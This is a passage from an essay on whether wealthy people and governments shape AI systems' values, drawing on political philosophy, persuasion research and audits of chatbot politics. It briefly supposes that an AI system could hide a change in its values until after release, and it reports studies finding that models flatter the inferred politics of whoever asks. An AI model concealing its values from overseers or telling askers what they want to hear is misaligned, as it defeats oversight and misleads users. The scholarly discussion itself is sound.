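These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that each elite can push opinion equally easily in either direction, that the public never resists, forgets or argues back, and that an elite has no influence while out of power. Polarisation here means an even split on one question, not hatred between groups or extreme views. The model doesn't specify why an elite wants a policy, so the elite could be benevolent.

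The most important assumption here is that the elite does not know what it will want next. This fits a government facing wars and recessions better than the factory's owner, who will never want a union. In the model, an elite with fixed aims and no rival would secure a bare majority and stop there, since more support would gain it nothing. It would seek the wide agreement that Marx and Gramsci described only if a rival might take power.

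A closely divided public would also be the easiest for an AI developer to misrepresent. With a weak drift penalty, an increase in public support for unions from 49% to 51% raises the share of a chatbot's answers that are pro-union from 40% to 60%.

### How well AI systems persuade

Whether persuasion is becoming cheap depends on how well AI does it, and Kunievsky cites evidence that AI does it well. In 2025 Bai and colleagues found that messages written by language models can persuade people on policy issues, and Schoenegger and colleagues found language models more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed. But someone who changes her mind about a policy may still value the same things.

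Professional canvassers are expensive and can talk to only one household at a time. An AI system can hold a million conversations at once for very little money, so skilled persuasion is already much cheaper, as Kunievsky assumes.

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. X's algorithm changed some users' opinions in about seven weeks by choosing which posts they saw, and apparently by showing them new accounts to follow. A chatbot that influenced which sources people read might have a similar effect.

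Suppose the factory's owner had each worker talk to a chatbot that openly argued against a union, and the chatbot persuaded 30% of the union's supporters, slightly more than the highest estimate for Fox News. Support among the workers would fall from 70% to 49%. One conversation with each worker would achieve more than half of what the owner's whole campaign did. The change might not last, since workers would go on talking to each other afterwards.

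Wealth still buys people's time and attention, even when good arguments cost almost nothing to produce. The union could use the same technology to write its reply, but the owner can bring workers to a conversation during paid hours, where the law allows it, while the union has to ask them to give up an evening.

An AI company already has that attention, because people choose to open its assistant every day. This brings it closer than any broadcaster has come to the case Hayek conceded, in which one producer could deliberately determine what people want. Users, journalists and competitors could see if the company argued openly, but they would find it harder to notice if the assistant slightly preferred some sources to others.

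## Whether an unequal origin discredits a value

If an AI assistant's choice of sources led millions of people to value something new, that value might still be good. The argument about wealth and power is consistent with this, because its sixth premise is only that AI systems shouldn't entrench an unfair advantage. But many people who make the argument also think a value deserves less trust if powerful people spread it, and they need to explain why its origin should matter.

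### How debunking arguments work

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief or value by pointing to what caused it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is native there. But the pill would have convinced you whether or not it was true, so you have no reason to hold the belief until you find other evidence.

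The same reasoning applies to a norm that a king's schools teach. Suppose you are undecided about whether subjects ought to obey their king, and you learn that most of them think so. You might count this in the norm's favour, since people often notice when a rule works badly. If *G* means that the norm is good and *E* that it is popular, the odds become

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\neg G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid \neg G)}$$

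Suppose you are 50% confident that obedience is a good norm, and that a good norm has an 80% chance of becoming popular and a bad one 20%. Learning that obedience is popular would raise your confidence to 80%. If you then learned that the king's schools would have made obedience popular whether or not it was good, its popularity would no longer be evidence that it is good, and your confidence would return to 50%. It would fall below 50% only if you thought kings were more likely to teach a norm when it was bad.

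The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false because of where it came from. If a soap company taught a town to wash its hands in order to sell more soap, the town would still be right to wash them. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to 1934. A few years later the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted that where a theory came from and whether it is justified are separate questions. He apparently had a personal reason, since the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he was writing in exile in Istanbul.

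Someone might object that there is no fact about which norms are good, only facts about what people value. On the simplest version of that view, a king could make obedience good by teaching people to value it. Many philosophers who tie goodness to people's attitudes avoid this result by counting only attitudes that would survive reflection and full information. Dale and Saad point out that, on this view, a value's history can still be evidence against it, because people might give the value up if they knew that history.

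### Williams's critical theory principle

The king has a further problem if he cites his subjects' acceptance as proof that he is entitled to rule. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argued that a state must be able to justify its power to each person it coerces, and that having the power is not itself a justification. He also proposed the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification for a ruler's coercive power does not count if that power produced their acceptance.

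Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, faults such acceptance for being circular. The subjects believe in the king because their teachers told them to, and they trust the teachers because the king's system gives teachers authority. They have no independent way to check either belief. In an earlier book, Williams wrote that someone who discovers that power is the *sole* reason she accepts a moral claim has no reason to go on accepting it. But a subject who remembers a civil war may have her own reasons for wanting a strong king, and the principle doesn't discredit those.

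Williams thought the principle was sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced by" power. He thought the case was easy when people accept a racial or gender hierarchy that puts them at the bottom. For other cases, according to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, he suggested asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. This test would identify people who accept their rulers only out of fear, but it might miss people who have been taught to believe in their rulers and would keep believing without the force.

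Aytac adds that acceptance can fail Williams's test even when nobody has dominated the people concerned. Some people identify with a government because of the power it exercises over others. The factory town's managers may be loyal to the owner partly because he gives them authority over the workers. If so, they are hardly his victims, but their loyalty is still poor evidence that his power is justified.

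### Obedience, honesty and equality

Suppose the king's schools teach children to obey him and not to lie. In a neighbouring republic, a rich family's foundation pays for textbooks, films and professorships that promote economic equality, until most people believe in it.

| Norm | Who gains | Does it help justify the power of whoever spread it? | What supports it once people know its history? |
|---|---|---|---|
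| Obedience to the king | Mainly the king | Yes | Perhaps the fear of disorder |
| Honesty | Nearly everyone, including the king | No | Everyday experience of trust and lies |
| Equality | Mostly poorer people | Not directly | Arguments about need and fairness |

If the schools and the foundation would have made these norms popular whether or not they were good, a survey finding 90% support is no evidence that any of them is good. This argument applies to all the norms, not only those that suit the powerful. The norms still differ in what else supports them and in their effects.

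A king gains from his subjects' honesty because truthful people are easier to tax. But his subjects gain from honesty too, and they can appeal to it when he breaks a promise. They also learn from experience what dealing with liars is like. A duty to tell the police the truth about one's neighbours would be much closer to obedience, even if a teacher covered both in the same lesson.

Honesty also has support in societies whose rulers disagreed about much else. This is some evidence for it, just as agreement between witnesses who have never met would be. Obedience to rulers is nearly as widespread, but that agreement is weaker evidence because every ruler had the same reason to teach it.

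The foundation's case separates the objection to self-interest from the objection to unequal influence. The family promoted a value that could cost it money, so self-interest is a weak explanation for the campaign, although the family may enjoy the praise. Yet it had far more influence over the republic's values than a poor family did. Anyone who objects to unequal influence as such should therefore object to the foundation as well as to the factory's owner. Someone who objects only to the owner is judging that equality is a better cause than keeping out a union. That judgment may be right, but the history of the two campaigns doesn't establish it.

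Whether people keep a value after learning its history is evidence about their reasons for holding it, and only indirectly about whether the value is good. Someone who knows that her parents taught her to be obedient may still believe in obedience, either because she has good reasons for it or because they taught it thoroughly. People can also give up a good value for a bad reason, such as refusing to wash their hands because they dislike the soap company that promoted it.

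### Hidden influences and unjust ones

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because her society has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. She is acting on her genuine values, so if something is wrong with her consent, the problem must be how she came to hold them. But everyone gets values from other people, so outside influence alone can't be the problem.

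In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) thinks the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox in the fable could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Someone who knows that an option is closed and deliberately teaches herself to want something else has made her own decision. Colburn doesn't object to unconscious processes in general, since people don't usually choose to feel hungry or sleepy.

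An influence can have a hidden sponsor without being covert in this sense. If a reader learns that the foundation paid for an article on equality and still finds its argument convincing, she knows that the argument is why she holds her view. But if the foundation's films had influenced viewers by making every selfish character ugly, the effect might have depended on viewers not noticing.

In a later chapter, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) argues that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. On this view, an AI system that helped the fox avoid grapes would do him no good. Bruckner replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. The test may also miss serious cases. Ruth knows how she came to be obedient, so her deference might pass, though Colburn allows that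 something may still be wrong with a person's situation even without covert influence.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that people are less autonomous when they act on adaptive preferences that injustice has helped to shape. Since consent matters because autonomy does, he argues, their consent carries less weight. Autonomy here can mean living by one's own deep commitments (nonalienation) or having the last word about one's life (sovereignty). John Stuart Mill argued that the state should not forcibly stop Mormon polygamy because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch criticises him for not asking what had shaped their will.

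On Enoch's account, someone who comes to love wheelchair basketball after an accident has lost no autonomy through injustice. Ruth's refusal of a college place does reflect such a loss if her upbringing was unjust. But Enoch draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because overruling Ruth would also take away her sovereignty. Applying his test also requires already knowing what is unjust. The factory's owner would deny that dismissing organisers was unjust, and the workers' loss of interest in unions can't prove him wrong.

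### The critic's values have a history too

Defenders of people's present values reply that their critics' values have a social origin too. Srinivasan applies this objection to her own feminism. She imagines an opponent who calls it the product of leftist indoctrination, because a different education would have given her different views. She replies that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught but has reflected on women's experiences, including her own, whereas patriarchal beliefs come from a false ideology. The opponent answers that she is assuming feminism is true to show that her way of forming beliefs is better.

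Srinivasan thinks neither side can describe the two methods in terms that the other would accept. The critic also has a problem if he relies on the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false one. She notes that people are much more likely to accept this principle if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford. If an accidental history undermines a belief, it undermines the critic's principle too. He could still be right, but he couldn't give anyone else a reason to agree.

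A person can answer the critic by claiming that her upbringing was lucky. We are lucky to live after Darwin, for example. The theologian William Paley died before Darwin was born and understandably believed that God had designed each species, but he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. A sincere Catholic theologian, by contrast, might have all of Srinivasan's evidence about homosexuality and still think it wrong. Srinivasan could not show without circular reasoning that she was the lucky one, but she thinks she is entitled to her view anyway. She also suggests that it matters who claims to be lucky, and is more troubled by governments that spread democracy by military force than by a worker who sees exploitation where the employer sees free exchange. This won't persuade the employer, who can reply that running a business taught him things his workers never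 had to learn.

Williams accepted that everyone's political convictions have obscure historical causes, but saw no reason to give them up for that, or to adopt someone else's. His critical theory principle is consistent with this because it is an objection only to a particular power producing the belief in its own legitimacy. Dale and Saad similarly distinguish global debunking arguments, which target every value of some kind, from local ones, which target a few. A global argument against socially formed values would also discredit the critic's objection to inequality. A local argument leaves the critic some values to reason with, although these still have to be defended in the ordinary way.

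Srinivasan also describes critics who ask what a value does and whose power it helps to entrench, setting aside whether it is justified. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, argues that the language of human rights spread from the 1970s partly because it helped powerful states justify intervening abroad, and that its focus on minimum standards did not prevent inequality from growing. The philosopher John Tasioulas replies that Moyn blames human rights for what people have done with them. But Moyn can explain why powerful people liked the language without denying that torture violates people's rights.

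This approach best suits the argument about wealth and power, because that argument is an objection to an effect. It also applies to the critic's own values without defeating itself. For example, communist officials held power for decades in the name of equality, and an egalitarian can condemn that while still believing in equality.

### Debunking arguments and AI

Dale and Saad write about values that evolution shaped, but much of what they say about AI alignment also applies to values that elites shaped. A developer that combines people's preferences might leave out those that rest on a debunked prejudice against outsiders, and might also have to include new ones. If people ignore the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any, that history weakens the case for ignoring them.

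By the arithmetic about the king, a developer who learned that his schools had produced the survey results would have lost some evidence for obedience but gained none for rebellion. The developer should treat the question as more open than it had seemed from the survey, but should not train its chatbot to take the other side. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, rival moral views hold seats according to how plausible they are, so a debunking argument could reduce a view's seats without removing them all.

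AI systems may also encounter these arguments. Dale and Saad worry that a system trained to discard tribal prejudices could also discard justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Removing the arguments from its training data probably wouldn't work, because their premises appear in so many places that a capable system could reconstruct the arguments. The system might even hide a change in its values until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home might hide her doubts until she moves out.

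### Upbringing and domination

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to fix the values of everyone born after it. He called the few people who would choose those values the conditioners. He thought older teachers had passed on a morality that also bound the teachers themselves, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would stand outside morality and shape the young for purposes the young know nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with chickens. Carlsmith takes up the book because advanced AI could put some people now alive in a position similar to the conditioners'.

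Lewis compares teachers who share the values they teach to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and teachers who don't to poultry-keepers. By that standard, a king who lies to children while teaching them not to lie is a poultry-keeper. But Ruth's mother would count as an old bird if she obeyed her own husband and sincerely believed that wives should. People can therefore do harm by teaching a value even when they sincerely hold it and live by it.

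Lewis believed only an objective morality could make such influence legitimate. Carlsmith points out that if morality is not objective, Lewis's argument counts against ordinary parents as well as conditioners. A small child has few settled values for a parent to respect, so a parent who teaches kindness is partly creating the person who will later approve of it. Carlsmith denies that this makes the child a slave, because people can reason and choose freely even when someone else helped cause their values. He also thinks forcing the right values into people's brains would be unacceptable even if morality were objective.

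Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent to an influence, understand it and are free to walk away, and how it changes their minds. He would let an opponent try to persuade him with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Developers do roughly the equivalent of adjusting neurons when they train an AI model.

Young children can't consent or leave, so their upbringing has to make them able to do both later. Most parents lose their power over a child as the child grows up, and friends, teachers and neighbours have influence too. But Ruth has had so little schooling that she would struggle to support herself if she came to disagree with her family. The king's subjects remain in his power all their lives. An upbringing becomes domination when it keeps the child from ever being able to reject it safely. We can apply this test without deciding whether obedience is good or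 whether anyone meant harm.

A parent's influence weakens over time, but an AI assistant that people consulted from childhood to old age could keep its influence throughout their lives. Carlsmith notes that even if everyone now alive voted on its values, the voters would be a tiny group compared with the people those values might later affect. Refusing to choose wouldn't solve the problem, since it would leave the outcome to chance or other people. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible choice of this kind. Developers can't ask future generations for consent, but they can avoid building systems whose values those generations couldn't change.

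## Whose values current AI systems carry

Developers can still retrain today's AI systems, so people have time to object to the values those systems have picked up. If the argument about wealth and power applies to these systems, their answers probably lean towards values that suit rich people and governments. The rich and powerful could influence those answers through the training text, the raters or the developers.

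### State media in the training text

The best evidence about training text concerns government influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. They compared its Chinese-language documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most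 of the copied text.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on more Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its Chinese answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web pages and other state-controlled news on the same subjects had weaker effects. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's answer to whether China was an autocracy from yes to no.

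Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. The researchers also tested four commercial models on 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. The less free a country's press was, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the local language rather than in English.

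People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China's government than people who write in English do, but decades of state media could be one reason. If so, a model trained on their posts would still absorb the state's influence.

People whose language has little text online may be the most exposed to governments' influence on models. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. Money also matters, because many private newspapers put their articles behind paywalls, while governments can afford to give theirs away. Waight and colleagues studied governments, but they expect any institution that publishes enough consistently worded text, including companies and churches, to have a similar influence.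 There is much less evidence on whether rich individuals influence models this way.

### Country and language

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran on 19 models in late 2024. They had the models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how positive its own description was, rather than asking for its opinions. Western models described people known for supporting equality, minorities and human rights more favourably than models from elsewhere did. Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China.

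The title credits these differences to the models' creators, but a developer's country also affects the text it trains on, the languages it supports and the laws it must obey. Buyl and colleagues could not separate these influences. The differences they found among American models are better evidence of developers' own choices, because those companies work under the same national laws and probably train on much of the same text.

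A model's apparent politics can change with the language it is tested in. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements about economic and social issues, in English, Spanish and French. They compared every pair of models to see which was further left. Between English and either of the other languages, four or five of the ten pairs switched order. Five would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated, although some of the models that switched had been close together. They also cite a study of five western European languages that used a different questionnaire and found hardly any differences between languages.

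Changing the language can shift different models in different directions. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out a dispute over territorial waters in English or Turkish, and scored how threatening their statements were from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama 4 was more threatening in Turkish than in English (0.77 versus 0.65), Google's Gemini was much less so (0.19 versus 0.48), and GPT-4o showed no clear difference. There were only ten games in each language, and each model always played the same country, so the role may explain part of the result. Still, the opposite shifts suggest that the text available in a language does not by itself determine how models behave in it.

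### Raters and the people who instruct them

Less is known about raters, beyond the young contractors in Southeast Asia and the badly paid Kenyan workers described earlier. Hua and Raley argue in *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) that the labour market for this work favours people whose tastes are close to educated, English-speaking norms. Hua works at Scale AI, which supplies such labour, but the essay contains no figures on who the raters are.

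Some raters now earn far more than those Kenyan workers did. In 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. Developers don't publish their raters' incomes, so outsiders can't tell whether poorly paid or well-paid raters have more influence.

The raters' class may matter less than their instructions. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the workers who train its chatbot Grok to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A rater who disagreed with the company about what counts as woke would still have to follow its guidance to keep the job. Recruiting more working-class raters would change little if the employer still decided which of their judgments were correct.

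### What developers have written down

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and still sees the Model Spec as a set of rules, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character.

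| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Claude must not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power | Nobody may use the models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life |
| Users' autonomy | Claude should respect people's decisions about their own lives and help them think for themselves | A model may raise what a user might later regret, but should not treat its guess about her considered wishes as her decision |
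| Contested values | By default, Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues | By default, a model should not slant political news to suit a user who has mentioned her party |
| Who has the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic also worries that people trying to seize power will no longer need soldiers, officials and employees once AI can do their work. It wants Claude to refuse to help, as those workers might have. But Claude's constitution also accepts that people seek power and advantage in many legitimate ways in ordinary political and economic life. Claude could still write honest leaflets for the factory's owner, since he is not trying to seize power.

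The rules on contested values would help the union more. After the owner's campaign, a chatbot trained on the town's preferences could almost never give the pro-union answer. A chatbot that followed either document would explain both sides, however many people the owner had converted. But its developer would still have to decide that unions were a contested question, and if the owner had converted everybody in the town, the developer would find no sign of a second side in the town's opinions.

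The companies have interests of their own. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider such harms to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. In March 2026 OpenAI argued against control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI writes the specification and sets its limits itself, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. OpenAI has changed parts of the specification after surveying the public, but no outside body had to approve either company's document.

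A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Owners and governments that wanted different answers

In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk has worried about in public for years. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, so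 Musk's control was far from complete.

This is the clearest case of a very rich man changing a model's politics, and it became public quickly because Musk announced what he was doing. Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. An owner who made a subtler change, such as making the model slightly more favourable to low taxes, might never have to explain it.

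Other companies have responded to outside pressure. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology he wanted to exclude. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a developer that wants government contracts may not want to maintain two versions of its model.

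Since August 2023, China's government has required companies to uphold "core socialist values" in the output of their generative AI and to pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models less than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

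Chinese training text alone doesn't explain the refusals. Switching to English made less difference than switching to an American model, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics. The Chinese model with the 10% refusal rate was the only one released before the rules took effect. But a university developed it, which might explain why it refused less often. Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved that the rules caused the refusals.

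### Left-leaning answers

Most audits have found that AI systems favour high taxes and strong unions, whereas one would expect them to oppose both if they simply had the values of the rich. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) cites one audit that placed most of 24 chatbots left of centre on both economic and social questions.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that models lean left because developers train them to be harmless and honest. In practice, being harmless means avoiding hate speech and discrimination, and being honest often means accepting expert opinion on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff thinks people on the left care more about preventing such harms and reject expert opinion less often. Developers do not train models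 to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives also value. He therefore sees attempts to remove the lean as attacks on alignment.

Hagendorff ran no experiment, though he cites research in which training models to be more truthful moved them politically left. His argument works better for climate change than for economics. Avoiding harm doesn't settle how heavily to tax the rich, because each side thinks the other's policy would hurt people. Honesty can also count against left-wing positions such as rent control, which most economists think reduces the supply of housing. The missing values still matter to the argument about wealth and power, because the king's schools taught respect for authority, and a chatbot without that value is less useful to anyone who rules by tradition.

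The lean may also depend partly on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used three questionnaires, one made up of survey questions that Americans had already answered. On the 500 of these questions that divided the parties most, they checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans. Then they added one sentence in which the asker stated a political identity or an occupation.

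| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Telling the models that the question came from a university researcher made little difference. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unidentified person asking the questions, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On 30 especially divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time and the Republicans' favourite 11%.

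Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models accommodate the presumed auditor. By their main measure, the models' answers shifted eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. That ratio is weak evidence of accommodation by itself, since a model that really leaned left would also have little room to move further left. The models' guesses about what the asker wanted are better evidence, but a model's account of its reasons may not match what produces its answers. The large shift for a conservative asker is still hard to reconcile with Hagendorff's view that a left-wing lean is inevitable, because all six models had been through alignment training and one sentence was enough to reverse their lean.

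A business that deploys a model can give it much more than one sentence of instructions. Bućan and colleagues instructed seven models to adopt one of twelve political personas, such as a hardline authoritarian or a radical economic leftist, and collected 63,700 answers. The instructions accounted for 88% of the variation on economic questions, and differences between the models accounted for less than 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the 88% is high partly because they chose extreme personas, but the models could have refused and rarely did. If the factory's owner supplied his workers with a chatbot, his instructions could matter more than which company's model he had bought.

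Models that agree with their users don't favour the rich in any obvious way, because a union organiser would get sympathetic answers too. But workers whose employer had persuaded them to share his views would also get answers supporting those views.

### Answers compared by income

Party labels are a poor guide to class, since both American parties have rich and poor voters. A better test would compare models' answers with those of people at different incomes, but few studies do this. The best known, a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared several language models with American survey respondents. According to Bućan and colleagues' summary, models trained on human feedback were disproportionately close to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, while base models tended to resemble people with lower incomes. This suggests that training on feedback, rather than on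 web text, moved the models towards the views of richer people.

The finding gives the argument some support, but it has limits. The models date from 2022 or earlier. Educated Americans also tend to earn more, so the models could have picked up the views of graduates and matched the rich only as a side effect. Many of the raters behind OpenAI's models of that period had degrees but lived in countries where few people earn an American middle-class income. A model can also share the views of the rich without serving their interests, because rich liberals often support higher taxes on themselves. A more direct study would ask current models about wages, rents, inheritance and strikes, and compare their answers with those of people who differ in income but not in education.

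### Markets and regulation

Perhaps developers' personal views shape AI systems less than customers and the law do. A company that annoys its customers loses them to a rival, and one that breaks the law can lose its business. If so, reformers should worry less about what Musk or Anthropic's staff believe and more about competition and regulation. This may not always hold, since training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can compete, and a government might take over the technology.

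Several of the findings fit this view. We would expect companies that want satisfied customers to build models that adjust their politics to whoever is asking. The Chinese models' refusals probably come from regulation. Research cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a similar pattern in newspapers, whose slant followed their readers' preferences and was explained little by ownership. But Fox News was apparently too partisan to attract the most viewers it could, and Musk changed Grok because he disliked an answer, not because customers were leaving.

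Even if the view is right, wealth and power still shape AI systems' values. Richer customers have more influence in a market, and a large employer that buys a chatbot for its staff can choose the chatbot's instructions. Regulation gives influence to whoever controls the government, which in China is one party. Although the developers' own opinions would matter less, the workers in the factory town would not necessarily gain influence.

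Customers also can't punish a bias they don't notice. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that someone who uses a chatbot in Spanish doesn't see what it tells people in English, so they have no reason to complain or switch companies. The public mostly scrutinizes English answers, which gives a company less reason to spend money checking answers in other languages.
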